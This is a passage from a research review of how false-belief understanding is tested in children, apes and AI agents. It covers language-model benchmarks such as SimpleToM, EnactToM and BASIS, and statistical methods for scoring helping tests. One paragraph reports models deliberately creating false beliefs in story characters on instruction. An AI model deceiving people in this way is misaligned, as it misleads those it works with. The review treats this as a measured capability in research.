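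Removing the whole table reduced task accuracy to zero. The researchers take this as evidence that tracking beliefs is essential, but the table also holds the robot's own record of where things are. Without that record, the robot can't fetch the apple, whatever beliefs it attributes to David. A fairer comparison would delete only the entries for people's beliefs.

Without the table, the timing of MindClaw's help worsened less than its task accuracy did. Its silence rate and precise intervention rate averaged 61.39 per cent. Since the silence rate cannot exceed 100 per cent, the precise intervention rate must have been at least 22.8 per cent, almost twice that of the best model used directly. Much of MindClaw's advantage in timing therefore came from something other than the table.

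### Waiting too long

In the main example from *MindHelper*, David is wrong about where an apple is, and the robot brings him the apple only after he has failed to find it. By then he is visibly searching, so the help is weak evidence of belief attribution, as it would be in a grid-world. The designers could avoid this by counting David as needing help as soon as he sets off for the wrong place, and by separately scoring any help that comes after he arrives.

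The researchers don't explain in the paper's main text how they made the episodes in which nobody needs help. This matters because if people in those episodes never search for anything, a robot can stay silent at the right times without considering their beliefs. The most useful episodes of this kind would match the others in everything the person visibly does.

The swap of two objects described earlier provides such episodes. Suppose Alice leaves an apple on the table and an orange in the fridge, and David swaps them either just before or just after she leaves the room. Until she is close, she can see that the fridge and table each hold something, but not what it is. If the robot should avoid unnecessary help, the table below gives the right response to what she does when she comes back.

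| What Alice does | If she missed the swap | If she saw the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Walks towards the table | Bring her the apple | Stay silent |
| Walks towards the fridge | Bring her the orange | Stay silent |
| Fills a glass at the sink | Stay silent | Stay silent |
| Puts a carrot on a chopping board and searches the drawers | Bring her a knife | Bring her a knife |

In the first two rows, an informed Alice is already heading for the object she wants, while a mistaken Alice is heading for the wrong one. The robot sees the same walk in both cases and has to decide whether to help. A robot that waits for her to search would act too late, and one that corrects every false belief would interrupt her at the sink. A robot that always fetches whatever someone has moved would fail the last row. These scenes need only actions that the simulators already support, and the two scenes in each matched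 pair could share almost all of their script.

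## Whether language-model agents act on the beliefs they can report

MindPower's scores could not show whether models fail to act on beliefs they have identified correctly. Other researchers have looked for this failure by asking language models about someone's beliefs and also giving them a task that depends on those beliefs. *Literal theory of mind* means answering correctly when asked about another's mental state, and *functional theory of mind* means acting correctly on the basis of that state. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of models that take actions, also calls the difference between them the "knowing-doing gap".

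### Predicting a partner and responding to it

In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) introduced the two terms after language models did surprisingly badly at rock, paper, scissors. The partner played the same move in all 100 rounds, and the models soon learned to predict it, but they kept playing all three moves about equally often.

The researchers measured literal theory of mind by the share of the partner's moves that a model predicted correctly. They measured functional theory of mind by *regret*, the number of points a model misses by not playing the best moves. A win is worth 1 point, a tie 0 and a loss −1, so a player who chooses at random misses an average of 1 point per round. Llama-2 70B Chat, a model from 2023, predicted 92 per cent of the moves but missed 0.86 points per round. It would have missed only 0.12 if it had played the winning reply to its own predictions.

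Llama-3 70B evidently had trouble working out the winning reply from a long prompt, which would have held it back however well it understood its partner. This may explain what looks like a failure to use a correct view of the partner. In a further test, the researchers told the model exactly what the partner would play next, and it still missed 0.24 points per round. A simple learning program that began without knowing the rules missed only 0.08.

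A version of DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, showed the opposite mismatch. It missed only 0.07 points per round although it predicted just 64 per cent of the moves. A player can learn which move wins without forming any view of the partner. Riemer and colleagues accept this and count any successful adaptation as functional theory of mind. Helping tests are stricter, because they have to show that the actor's beliefs were the reason the helper acted well.

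### Why a model may pass a familiar story

Language models learn from huge amounts of text, which may include the research papers that describe false-belief tests, as Ma, Sansom and colleagues point out in *Towards A Holistic Landscape of Situated Theory of Mind* (2023). A model that has read many versions of the Sally–Anne story could answer "the basket" simply because that is the usual answer.

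Michal Kosinski tried to prevent this by having an assistant write 40 new stories. According to the survey *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4 solved about as many of them as six-year-olds do. In 2023, Tomer Ullman showed that small changes to such stories could make GPT-3.5 answer wrongly. In one story, someone finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and expects chocolate. If the bag is transparent, she can see the popcorn and has no false belief, but the model tended to answer as if she did. Later work traced many of these errors to a poor grasp of physical properties such as transparency, so not all of them show a failure to represent beliefs.

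Researchers have also looked inside the models. Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026), in *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, studied mainly Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model. They found that one group of its components detects when a representation differs from the current state of the world, and another retrieves the answer. The first group also responds to out-of-date photographs, which involve nobody's beliefs. *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) used stories that rule out copying, familiar templates and a preference for whatever came last as explanations, and still found that models keep a character's belief separate from reality.

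A general mechanism of this kind could be enough for helping, since a scripted grid-world actor's false belief is also just an out-of-date record. But a question such as "Where will Sally look?" prompts the model to compare Sally's view with the facts. If someone only asks the model to help, it has to make the comparison unprompted. A model could therefore answer questions about beliefs correctly and still ignore those beliefs when it acts.

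### The first tests that linked beliefs to choices

*How FaR Are Large Language Models From Agents with Theory-of-Mind?* (Zhou, Madaan and colleagues, 2023) turns about 500 Sally–Anne stories into a written helping test called Thinking for Doing. In one story, Owen leaves the room while a suit is in a cupboard, and Nathan then moves it to a basket. Both men plan to use the suit soon. The model must say whom it would help by giving information, rather than where Owen will look. The answer is Owen, because Nathan already knows where the suit is.

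In the summer of 2023, GPT-4 answered 93 per cent of the ordinary belief questions correctly but chose the right person only 50 per cent of the time. Google's PaLM 2 Unicorn scored 87 and 30 per cent. Random guessing would score about 50 per cent on the belief questions and 26 per cent on the choice of person, which accounts for some of the difference. People found the choice easy. In a sample of about 80 stories, at least 17 of 20 raters agreed on each one.

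Accuracy rose sharply when the researchers told the models where Owen would look. It also rose, especially for PaLM 2, when they said only that the useful information was about an object's location. That hint contains no information about anyone's beliefs, so part of the models' difficulty was working out what kind of help the question meant. GPT-4's score rose from 50 to 71 per cent when a prompt told it to predict what might happen next and then consider how to help.

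Nathan serves as a comparison because he has the same goal as Owen but a true belief. A model could still choose correctly by picking whoever was out of the room during the move, so the test doesn't separate false belief from ignorance. The story also states the goal, so the model doesn't have to infer it.

*SimpleToM* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) used 1,147 two-sentence stories in which one person lacks an important fact. In one, a can of Pringles contains mouldy crisps, and Mary picks it up in a supermarket and walks to the cashier. The model has to say whether Mary is aware of the mould, whether she will pay for the can or report the mould, and whether paying was reasonable. Guessing would score 50 per cent on each question. A later version of the paper added newer models, including GPT-5 from 2025.

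| Model | Is she aware? | What will she do? | Was that reasonable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (2024) | 95.6% | 49.5% | 15.3% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) | 97.9% | 67.0% | 24.9% |
| o1-preview (2024) | 95.6% | 84.1% | 59.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (2025) | 97.3% | 73.8% | 65.8% |
| GPT-5 (2025) | 98.5% | 64.4% | 40.0% |

Scores far below 50 per cent suggest the models were judging Mary by facts she didn't have. When Gu and colleagues reminded Claude 3.5 Sonnet of its own answer about her awareness, its scores rose to 96.9 per cent for predicting her behaviour and 84.1 per cent for judging it. The same reminder raised GPT-4o's judgement score to only 42.2 per cent, so that model sometimes failed to use the information even when it was in the prompt.

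None of these questions requires the model itself to act. The gap is between the model's different answers about Mary, and by Riemer and colleagues' definition even predicting her behaviour counts as literal theory of mind. The study adds that an answer about someone's awareness doesn't automatically inform the next answer.

### EnactToM: private facts and few messages

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, May 2026) gives models 300 tasks in simulated three-dimensional households, nearly all for two or three agents. The agents in each task share a goal, and in half of the tasks they also have private goals. Each agent receives facts that the others don't have, called *secrets*, such as which cabinet an object belongs in. Each agent can send only a limited number of messages, and some agents can't enter certain rooms. In more than half of the tasks, an agent can message only certain partners.

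A coding agent writes each task's goal in a formal language that combines two kinds of statement. Physical statements describe the house, for example that a bowl is on a table. Statements about knowledge use an operator, K:

- K_B(the bowl is on the table) means that agent B knows the bowl is on the table, because B has seen it there or someone has told B.
- K_A(K_B(the bowl is on the table)) means that agent A knows that B knows this.

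The tasks use up to three such levels. An automated planner can check that some sequence of actions and messages within the limits would achieve the whole goal.

Only the physical statements count towards success. At the end of the episode, the knowledge statements become questions about what another agent would say, for instance about whether a cabinet is open. Every task therefore gives separate scores for acting and reporting. The operator records who knows a fact and who doesn't, so these tasks mainly concern ignorance rather than false belief.

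Agents can also fail because they get lost or can't pick something up. To remove tasks that were too hard for such reasons, the researchers first ran each task with every secret revealed to every agent, and rejected it if the agents still failed. Without this check, 51 per cent of the generated tasks would have been unsolvable even with full information.

The baseline, in which agents are told all the secrets, is a useful control, and a similar one would improve the household helping tests. But passing it once shows only that agents can complete the task, and they may still drop an object or run out of time in the real test. Sharing the secrets also saves them the work of asking questions and passing on facts. Running all seven tested models on the final tasks with the secrets revealed would help, because comparing the two scores would show how much each model loses when information is divided.

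In one failed episode, agent 0 knew that a picture frame belonged in cabinet 43, which was in a kitchen it couldn't enter. It spent 15 turns on other jobs without telling anyone. Meanwhile, agent 1 guessed cabinet 40 and asked agent 2 to put the frame there. Agent 0 sent the right number on turn 16, after agent 2 had used up its only message and put the frame in the wrong place. This resembles a helper that watches someone walk to the wrong box and speaks up too late.

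Juneja and colleagues examined 40 failures and attributed 37 to problems of this kind, including messages to the wrong partner and requests that a partner couldn't carry out. Some of these attributions are doubtful. In one example, an agent opens a fridge and never tells its partners, but since the fridge is open, the silence can't by itself have caused the failure. Better evidence comes from a version in which the secrets could include instructions about whom to tell and what to say. The average success rate rose from 26.7 to 43.5 per cent, which suggests that deciding what others need to know was a large part of the difficulty.

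### Does EnactToM show a gap?

The researchers divided the tasks into a standard and a hard split. On the hard split, none of the seven models completed any task in all three runs. In the abstract, the researchers contrast this 0 per cent with an average of 45.0 per cent for reporting, but the 45.0 per cent is an average over single runs. The table gives single-run averages for both abilities, as of May 2026.

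| Model | Standard: acting | Standard: reporting | Hard: acting | Hard: reporting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-Pro | 39.2% | 27.5% | 6.7% | 63.3% |
| Gemini-Flash | 42.5% | 27.5% | 4.2% | 42.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.5% | 17.5% | 3.3% | 44.2% |
| o3 | 12.5% | 34.2% | 5.0% | 52.5% |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 5.8% | 5.0% | 5.8% | 44.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.8% | 21.7% | 3.3% | 31.7% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 2.5% | 0.0% | 8.3% | 36.7% |
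| Average | 18.7% | 19.1% | 5.2% | 45.0% |

The 45.0 per cent in the abstract is correct as an average, but the paper's introduction wrongly gives it as the highest score, which was Gemini-Pro's 63.3 per cent. A fair comparison on the hard split shows a large gap between acting and reporting, with scores of 5.2 and 45.0 per cent in single runs, and 0 and about 16 per cent for success in all three runs.

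On the standard split, there is no average gap between how well models report beliefs and how well they act on them. Gemini-Pro and Gemini-Flash were better at acting, GPT-5.4 was equally good at both, and o3 was much better at reporting. If models could generally report beliefs but not act on them, a gap in favor of reporting should appear in both splits.

The way the researchers generated the tasks may have produced some of the gap. The coding agent received example tasks to imitate, and GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet or DeepSeek-v3.2 had failed 80 per cent of these for the standard split and 90 per cent for the hard one. According to an appendix, the pipeline then kept a new task only if a model failed it under normal conditions and passed it with the secrets revealed. This process selected tasks on which models failed to act, regardless of whether they could report the relevant beliefs.

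Suppose a model acts correctly on half of all possible tasks and reports correctly on half, and that success at one is unrelated to success at the other. If a researcher keeps only the tasks on which the model acted wrongly, its acting score falls to zero and its reporting score stays at 50 per cent. The researcher can't infer from this gap how the model would do on tasks chosen another way.

Selection can't be the whole explanation. The Gemini models supplied none of the failed examples, yet their acting scores fell furthest, so the hard tasks are difficult for other models too. Selection also doesn't explain why reporting scores more than doubled from the standard split to the hard one. Perhaps the questions were easier. Each answer is "true", "false" or "unknown" for a fact named in the question, so guessing may account for some of the correct answers.

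The results are also less precise than they look, because the paper describes 150 tasks in each split but its percentages and margins of error fit about 40 tasks. Kimi-K2.5, GPT-5.4-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 didn't complete all of their runs, and the missing runs counted as failures. EnactToM is therefore good evidence that these models often failed to pass on what their partners needed, but weak evidence of a general gap between reporting beliefs and acting on them.

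### Planning what others will believe

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (June 2026) compared, task by task, a model's ability to act on characters' beliefs with its ability to report them. In the acting tasks, the model was given a list of beliefs that characters should end up with. It could move objects and send characters in and out of rooms so that they saw what they needed to see to form those beliefs. In a matching set of questions, the model read a story in which the same beliefs came about and had to say who believed what. It passed the set only if it answered every question correctly.

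| Model | Acting: false-belief tasks passed | Answering: matching question sets passed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79.5% | 76.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 47.5% | 80.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 36.4% | 80.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.6% | 84.1% |

The four models answered questions about equally well, but only GPT-5 acted as well as it answered. In 74 of the 440 tasks, it also acted correctly after failing the matching questions. So at least one model from 2025 had no overall gap between answering and acting in this setting. The setting is easier in one respect, because the goals are themselves beliefs and the model can't overlook them. A helper usually has to notice for itself that someone's belief matters.

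An agent can use the same ability to create false beliefs, for example by sending someone out of the room before moving a toy so that she is wrong about where it is. GPT-5 was the only model that did better than the 40 human participants. People and models all did better at creating true beliefs than false ones, which the researchers consider encouraging. The models had no reason to deceive anyone other than the instruction to do it, so the tasks don't show whether a model would deceive someone on its own initiative.

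### BASIS: requests that rest on a mistake

A user's request to an AI assistant sometimes comes from a false belief. *BASIS* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models notice when this happens. In its main example, a programmer sees an error message saying that Python can't find a package. He thinks the package is missing and asks the assistant to reinstall it. The package is installed, but the program is running in a different Python environment. Reinstalling the package as before would not fix the error, so the assistant should run the program in the environment that has the package.

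The test has 390 such cases: 120 about personal preferences, 100 about education, 100 about software and 70 about culture. In one of the cultural cases, a cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock cube. One model suggested thickening the mixture with egg yolk or cornflour, while GPT-5 explained that the paste shouldn't go in the pot and described how to prepare it properly. Language models wrote most of the material from existing datasets, and human raters checked its quality.

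The researchers compared two prompts. The first only asks the model to help, and separate requests ask what the user believes and what kind of person the user is. The second tells the model to infer the user's belief and background, then use them in its solution. A language model marked the solutions out of 100. The study first appeared in February 2026. The scores below are averages over the four subjects and come from a revised version from that autumn.

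| Model | Asked only to help | Told to infer the belief first | Told to infer it, with ten turns of earlier conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 24.4 | 37.5 | 68.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 37.9 | 69.4 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.3 | 47.5 | 61.5 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.6 | 31.2 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 13.8 | 15.7 | 42.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 5.5 | 11.2 | 28.5 |

Telling models to first infer the belief raised every model's average by between 2 and 13 points. But Claude Sonnet 5's score on preferences fell from 31.9 to 27.5, and Qwen3.5-9B did not improve on software. More thinking alone doesn't explain the gains. When the researchers told GPT-5.6-Sol only to reason step by step, it scored 26.0, barely more than with the plain request.

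They also gave models the correct description of the user's belief and background, which generally improved the solutions. Descriptions taken from other users made the average solution worse, so the models were responding to what the descriptions said. However, a correct description of the user's mistake is also a strong clue to the real problem.

Including the earlier conversation made a much bigger difference than changing the prompt. The models never receive the true state of affairs and have to infer it from the user's request and observations, so without the conversation they may have little evidence. A model that reinstalls the package may therefore have ignored the programmer's belief or made the same mistake he did. Ruan and colleagues didn't test the plain request with the conversation included, so it is unclear whether the instruction would still help a model that had more of the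 facts.

The scoring may also favour Qwen3.8-27B, which marked all the solutions, including its own. In a sample, its marks agreed with those of human experts 83 per cent of the time, but this doesn't rule out such a bias.

### Reminding models, or keeping track for them

The effect of the BASIS instruction fits the earlier results with hints and reminders, and it also appears when models work together. In two existing teamwork tests where each agent has only part of the information, Ruan and colleagues told agents to consider what the others might know and think. Qwen3.8-27B's score rose from 67.4 to 75.3 on one test and from 29.6 to 34.9 on the other, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash improved by similar amounts. Much of the gap therefore seems to arise because models don't consider beliefs unless prompted.

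A program that tracks beliefs can improve a model's answers more than a prompt telling the model to track them itself. *UserHarness* (Qian, Liu and Ji, May 2026) describes a program that turns a story into a record of what each character saw and believed, then checks each possible answer against it. Across five sets of theory-of-mind questions, GPT-5.4 averaged 72.6 per cent when it answered directly, 77.7 per cent when the prompt told it to write such a record itself, and 95.6 per cent when the program maintained the record. These scores measure answers, so they don't show whether the record would improve the help a model gives. But they show that a strong model in 2026 still made many mistakes when reporting beliefs, and a failure to act well may begin with those mistakes.

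None of these studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, both available by September 2026. GPT-5 differed so much from other models of its time in the June study that the older scores are a poor guide to what the newest models would do.

### Matched requests

All 390 users in BASIS are mistaken, so a model that challenged every request could do well without inferring what anyone believed. Ruan and colleagues also examined real conversations between programmers and coding assistants, and judged 47 per cent of the requests to be incomplete or incorrect. The assistants detected the problem and adapted in only 19.1 per cent of those cases. The other 53 per cent had no such flaw, and an assistant that challenged them would have been a nuisance.

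A design like that of the two-box test could fix this. Suppose a second programmer gets the same error message and also asks the assistant to install the package. Earlier in the conversation, she looked at both environments, saw that her current one lacked the package and the other had it, and decided to stay in the current one. She knows why she got the error, so the assistant should install the package where she is working. The first programmer, who thinks the package isn't installed anywhere, needs the assistant to switch environments instead.

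The assistant should be able to inspect both environments so that it knows the facts. The computer, the error and the final request are the same in both cases, so the assistant can learn what each programmer has seen only from the earlier conversation. It would give the man the wrong help if it followed every request literally, and the woman if it always looked for a mistake. Asking the assistant afterwards what each programmer believed would show whether it chose wrongly because it misread the belief or because it didn't use it.

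## Scoring the help and analysing the results

An assistant that challenges every request could look excellent or useless, depending on how the experimenter scores it. Several scoring choices can change the result in this way, so the experimenter should make them before collecting any data.

### What to score

The simplest measure is the helper's first choice, such as the first box it opens or touches. Coders rarely disagree about this, and in the three-box study by Priewasser and colleagues, two coders agreed on 87 of 90 trials. But a child may open a box for reasons other than helping. Another measure is the target of the help, which is the object the actor receives or the fact she learns. This is closer to the purpose of the test, but scoring it requires a rule for when the helper has finished, such as counting only the first object it hands over.

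Timing matters because late help is weak evidence of belief attribution. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) scored timing separately from the amount of help. Twenty experts judged 8,000 responses by ten language models to everyday situations where nobody had asked for help, such as an upcoming trip in someone's calendar. When the experts rejected an offer of help, they recorded whether it came too early or too late, and whether it did too little or too much. Of all the rejected responses, 61 per cent came too early or did too much. *HALO* doesn't test false beliefs, but a helping test could use the same labels.

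The number of interventions can reveal more than the success rate, as in the grid-world study by Nguyen and colleagues.

Restraint should be measured separately. *PhysiOmniDuplex-Bench* (2026), a test of assistants in physical surroundings, uses a *false-intervention rate*, the share of sessions in which the system speaks although nobody needs help. The results in *HALO* show why a low rate of missed opportunities is not enough. Qwen3.8-27B never failed to act when it should have, but it did nothing in only 0.38 per cent of cases, and the experts accepted 55 per cent of its responses. Gemini 3.8 Flash did nothing in 30 per cent of cases and was wrong to do so in about a quarter of those, but it had the highest acceptance rate, at 73 per cent.

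An experimenter can record all five measures but should name one in advance as the main result. With five unrelated measures and the usual threshold of p < .05, a helper that ignores beliefs would have a 23 per cent chance of producing at least one "significant" difference.

### Why the false-belief condition is not enough

In this invented example, four helpers each take part in 100 false-belief episodes, where they should fetch the object, and 100 true-belief episodes, where they should open the box the actor is trying to open.

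| Helper | Fetches when the actor is mistaken | Fetches when the actor knows the truth | Correct in all 200 episodes | Difference between conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always fetches the object | 100 | 100 | 50% | 0 points |
| Always opens the box the actor tries | 0 | 0 | 50% | 0 points |
| Usually fetches the object | 90 | 60 | 65% | 30 points |
| Uses the actor's belief, with some errors | 80 | 15 | 82.5% | 65 points |

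In the false-belief episodes alone, the helper that always fetches the object scores 100 per cent, and the helper that uses the actor's belief comes third. But the helper that always fetches fails every true-belief episode. The main score should therefore be the percentage of false-belief episodes in which the helper fetches the object minus the percentage of true-belief episodes in which it does.

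Overall accuracy gives the same ranking here only because the two kinds of episode are equally common. With 180 false-belief episodes and 20 true-belief ones, an agent that always fetched would be correct 90 per cent of the time, but the difference between its fetching rates in the two kinds of episode would still be zero.

The experimenter should publish the fetching rate for each actor as well as the difference between the two rates. A helper that fetches the object in 95% of trials with the mistaken actor and 30% with the informed one has the same 65-point difference as a helper that fetches it in 70% and 5%. But the first helper is much more likely to fetch for either actor, perhaps because it assigns a higher prior probability to the actor wanting the object.

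With matched episodes, the experimenter can calculate the difference within each pair and then average across pairs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for comparing two language models on the same questions, and the same reasoning applies to two conditions on the same map. If some maps make fetching more likely in both conditions, pairing removes that variation from the comparison. When the scores in the two conditions vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5, pairing halves the variance of the estimated difference. (Miller's worked example gives a reduction of one-third, but his formula gives one-half.)

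### Missing and ambiguous help

In their first study, Priewasser and colleagues tested 45 children and analysed 28. Of the other 17, ten were fussy, two responded unclearly, two never touched a box, and three were left out because a parent or teacher made an error. Such exclusions are often unavoidable, but they can bias the result if the excluded children would have chosen differently from the rest.

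An experimenter can check how much infants who never help could change a result by calculating it with different assumptions about their choices. In the two-box experiment by Buttelmann and colleagues, 23 of 31 infants aged 18 months went to the toy's box in the false-belief condition and 6 of 29 did so in the true-belief condition, a difference of 54 points. These figures include infants who needed a parent's help. Another 18 infants never helped. If nine of them had been in each condition and all had made the choice that counts against the hypothesis, the difference would have been only 18 points, which could easily be chance. If all had made the choice that supports it, the difference would have been 64 points. Neither extreme is likely, but the range shows how much the finding depends on the infants who never helped.

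The same method works for ambiguous records. *WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of office agents, could not always establish whether an agent had read the evidence it needed. It therefore reported the results twice, once assuming that the agent had read the evidence in every unclear case and once assuming that it had not.

Recoding can matter as much as exclusion. The table shows the effect of recoding in the first study by Priewasser and colleagues, where two children showed the actor the empty box before revealing the toy.

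| Scoring rule | False belief: toy's box | True belief: toy's box | Difference | Two-tailed p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First box touched | 11 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 21 points | .42 |
| Two children recoded as helping with the toy | 13 of 14 | 8 of 14 | 36 points | .077 |

Neither p value is below .05, but the recoded result looks close to significant and the other does not. Recoding was reasonable here, but an experimenter who decides to recode after seeing the data may look harder for reasons to do so in one condition than in the other. In the true-belief condition, a child who opened the empty box and then the toy's box would simply count as having made the expected choice. It would be better to define the target of help in advance and apply that definition to both conditions, with coders who don't know which condition they are watching. The experimenter can then report the first choice as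 a check.

Reporting how much prompting each child needed is also useful. Only 11 of the 28 children helped before anyone spoke to them, and four waited for a parent or teacher to prompt or assist them. If the difference between conditions appeared only after heavy prompting, the adults' behaviour might explain it.

Doing nothing is a legitimate response from an artificial agent and must stay in the data, but researchers differ on how to treat crashes and unreadable answers. Pei and colleagues excluded them, whereas Juneja and colleagues counted missing runs as failures. Excluding them measures the quality of the help a system manages to give, while counting them as failures measures how far someone could rely on the system. If many runs are missing, the experimenter should report both scores.

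### Comparing theories with Bayes factors

Priewasser and colleagues used *Bayes factors* to compare how well two theories predicted the data. A p value can't show this, because it only indicates how surprising the data would be if there were no effect. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data under one hypothesis divided by their probability under another. By the convention the researchers follow, a value above 3 is moderate evidence for the first hypothesis and a value above 10 is strong evidence. Values below 1/3 and 1/10 are moderate and strong evidence, respectively, for the second.

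They applied this to the new false-belief condition with the third box, where 18 children went to the toy's box, B, and six went to C, the empty box that the actor was trying. They compared each theory with a null hypothesis that children had no preference between B and C. The formula is:

BF = B(a + k, b + n − k) ÷ B(a, b) × 2ⁿ

Here n is the number of children and k is the number who made the choice that the theory predicts. B is the beta function, which for whole numbers is B(x, y) = (x − 1)!(y − 1)! ÷ (x + y − 1)!. Under the null hypothesis, any particular sequence of n choices has a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ, which gives the last term. A theory predicts a range of plausible proportions, and the numbers a and b determine where that range lies and how wide it is. The ratio of beta functions is the probability of the same sequence, averaged over that range.

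Priewasser and colleagues took a and b from the original two-box experiment. They based the mentalist prediction on the true-belief condition, where 30 children chose the box the actor was trying and seven chose the toy's box. They based the teleological prediction on the false-belief condition, where 28 chose the toy's box and nine chose the other.

| Prediction | a, b | Bayes factor with recoding | Bayes factor by first box touched |
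|---|---|---|---|
| Most children open C (mentalist) | 30, 7 | 0.00076 (k = 6) | 0.0018 (k = 8) |
| Most children go to B (teleological) | 28, 9 | 17.8 (k = 18) | 2.2 (k = 16) |

The first column of results matches the published values of 0.00076 and 17.86, apart from a small discrepancy in the second value. The data are about 1,300 times more probable if children had no preference than under the mentalist prediction. They are about 18 times more probable under the teleological prediction than if children had no preference.

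The last column applies the formula to the children's first choices, without recoding. The evidence against the mentalist prediction remains very strong, but the evidence for the teleological one drops from strong to inconclusive. Two children account for the whole change. Leaving out every child who chose the centre box has a smaller effect, giving published values of 0.005 and 9.09.

Because both calculations use the same null hypothesis, dividing one Bayes factor by the other compares the two predictions directly. The teleological prediction does better by a factor of about 24,000 with recoding and about 1,200 without it. These ratios compare only two specific predictions about how many children go to each box, and other theories could make the same predictions. Belief attribution with a high goal prior, or tracking only ignorance, would get the same Bayes factor of 17.8 if it predicted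 the same range.

A useful comparison is a vague hypothesis with no theory behind it, which sets a and b to 1 so that every proportion is equally likely. Its Bayes factor against no preference is 5.0. Even the recoded data are therefore only about 3.6 times as likely under the teleological prediction as under the vague hypothesis.

Bayes factors can also show that a study is inconclusive. Priewasser and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor of 2.81 for the difference between conditions in their first study, which favours the original finding but not strongly enough to settle the matter. A reader who saw only the p value of .077 might call the study a failed replication.

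### What counts as one observation

The usual formulas for margins of error assume that observations are independent, but six choices by the same ape are not, because an ape that prefers a particular kind of help will probably show that preference every time. *GYROval* (2026), a test of cultural values in language models, uses a correction from survey research called the *design effect*, 1 + ρ(n − 1), where n is the number of observations per individual and ρ is the correlation between them. The two-box experiment in Leipzig had 34 apes and 204 trials. If ρ were 0.3, the design effect would be 2.5, and the 204 trials would contain about as much information as 82 independent ones.

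For agents that learn by training, each independently trained run counts as one individual. Training involves chance, so the same program can produce a helper that tracks beliefs in one run and one that ignores them in the next. *Why2Speak* (2026), a study of models that can choose not to act, therefore uses the training run as the unit of analysis when it compares ways of rewarding a model.

Suppose a researcher trains six helpers and tests each on 500 false-belief and 500 true-belief episodes. The differences between conditions are 70, 68, 72, 66, 3 and 69 points. They average 58, which is not close to any one helper's result. Treating all 6,000 episodes as independent would give a margin of error of at most 2.5 points, while treating each helper as one observation gives a margin of 28 points. The individual results are more informative than either margin because they show that five helpers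 learned to use the actor's belief and one did not.

Six runs may be too few. *CRAX* (2026) trained each of several learning methods 20 times on simulated tasks. The margin of error fell from about 90 per cent of the average score with two runs to 40 per cent with three and 22 per cent with five. On two tasks, the first three runs had such similar scores that the margin looked smaller than it did with all 20. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) advises that five runs are almost never enough for strong claims, and that even 30 can be too few when results are very uneven. It also recommends plotting each run separately.

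If the claim is about one trained helper, the researcher needs to test only that helper, but over many different episodes. The result won't show whether the training method would work again.

Language models usually come already trained, so researchers tend to run the same model several times on each task. Repeated runs show how consistently the model handles that task, but they don't show how it would do on other tasks. If each of M tasks has N runs, the variance of the average success rate is:

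(T + R/N) ÷ M

T is the variance in true success rates between tasks, and R is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task shrink only the second term, while more tasks shrink both. The table uses the values from Miller's example, in which true success rates are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so T is 1/12 and R is 1/6.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Total runs | Standard error |
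|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 5.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 7.6 points |
| 20 | 100 | 2,000 | 6.5 points |

One hundred tasks with a single run each give a more precise estimate than 20 tasks with 100 runs each. In *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, Milletarì and Kundu (2026) simulated 20 tasks with 20 runs each and found that treating all 400 runs as separate tasks gave a standard error of 2.5 points, when the correct value was 7.3.

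Tasks that share a template are not fully independent. A hundred stories about someone moving an object while its owner is out may provide only as much evidence as far fewer independent tests. Miller found that accounting for such groups tripled the standard error on one reading test with many questions about each passage. A helping test should therefore vary its plots as well as its names and objects.

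### Average success, success once and success every time

Researchers summarise repeated runs in three main ways. Average success is the share of all runs that succeed. *Pass@k* is the probability that at least one of k runs on a task succeeds, and *pass^k* is the probability that all k succeed. An invented example with ten tasks and three runs per task shows how they differ.

| Model | Results on the ten tasks | Average success | At least one of three | All three |
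|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Succeeds every time on six tasks and never on four | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | Succeeds twice on eight tasks and once on two | 60% | 100% | 0% |

The models have the same average but different problems. Model A fails on particular tasks, which the researcher can check for a common feature, such as a double swap. Model B can do every task, but none of them reliably.

Real agents fall between these extremes. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran several coding agents ten times on 500 software problems. One agent solved 34.4 per cent of the problems in an average run. It had a 52.9 per cent chance of solving a problem at least once in five runs, and a 15.5 per cent chance of solving it all five times. Across all the agents and settings, the success rates of the best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage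 points, even with the models' random sampling turned off.

When there are more runs than k, the researcher can average over every possible set of k runs. With c successes in m runs, the estimates for one task are:

- at least one success: 1 − C(m − c, k) ÷ C(m, k)
- all successes: C(c, k) ÷ C(m, k)

C(m, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from m. A model that succeeds in six of ten runs therefore scores 1 − 4/120 = 97 per cent for at least one success in three, and 20/120 = 17 per cent for three out of three. Cubing the success rate of 0.6 instead gives 22 per cent, which illustrates the upward bias that Milletarì and Kundu describe.

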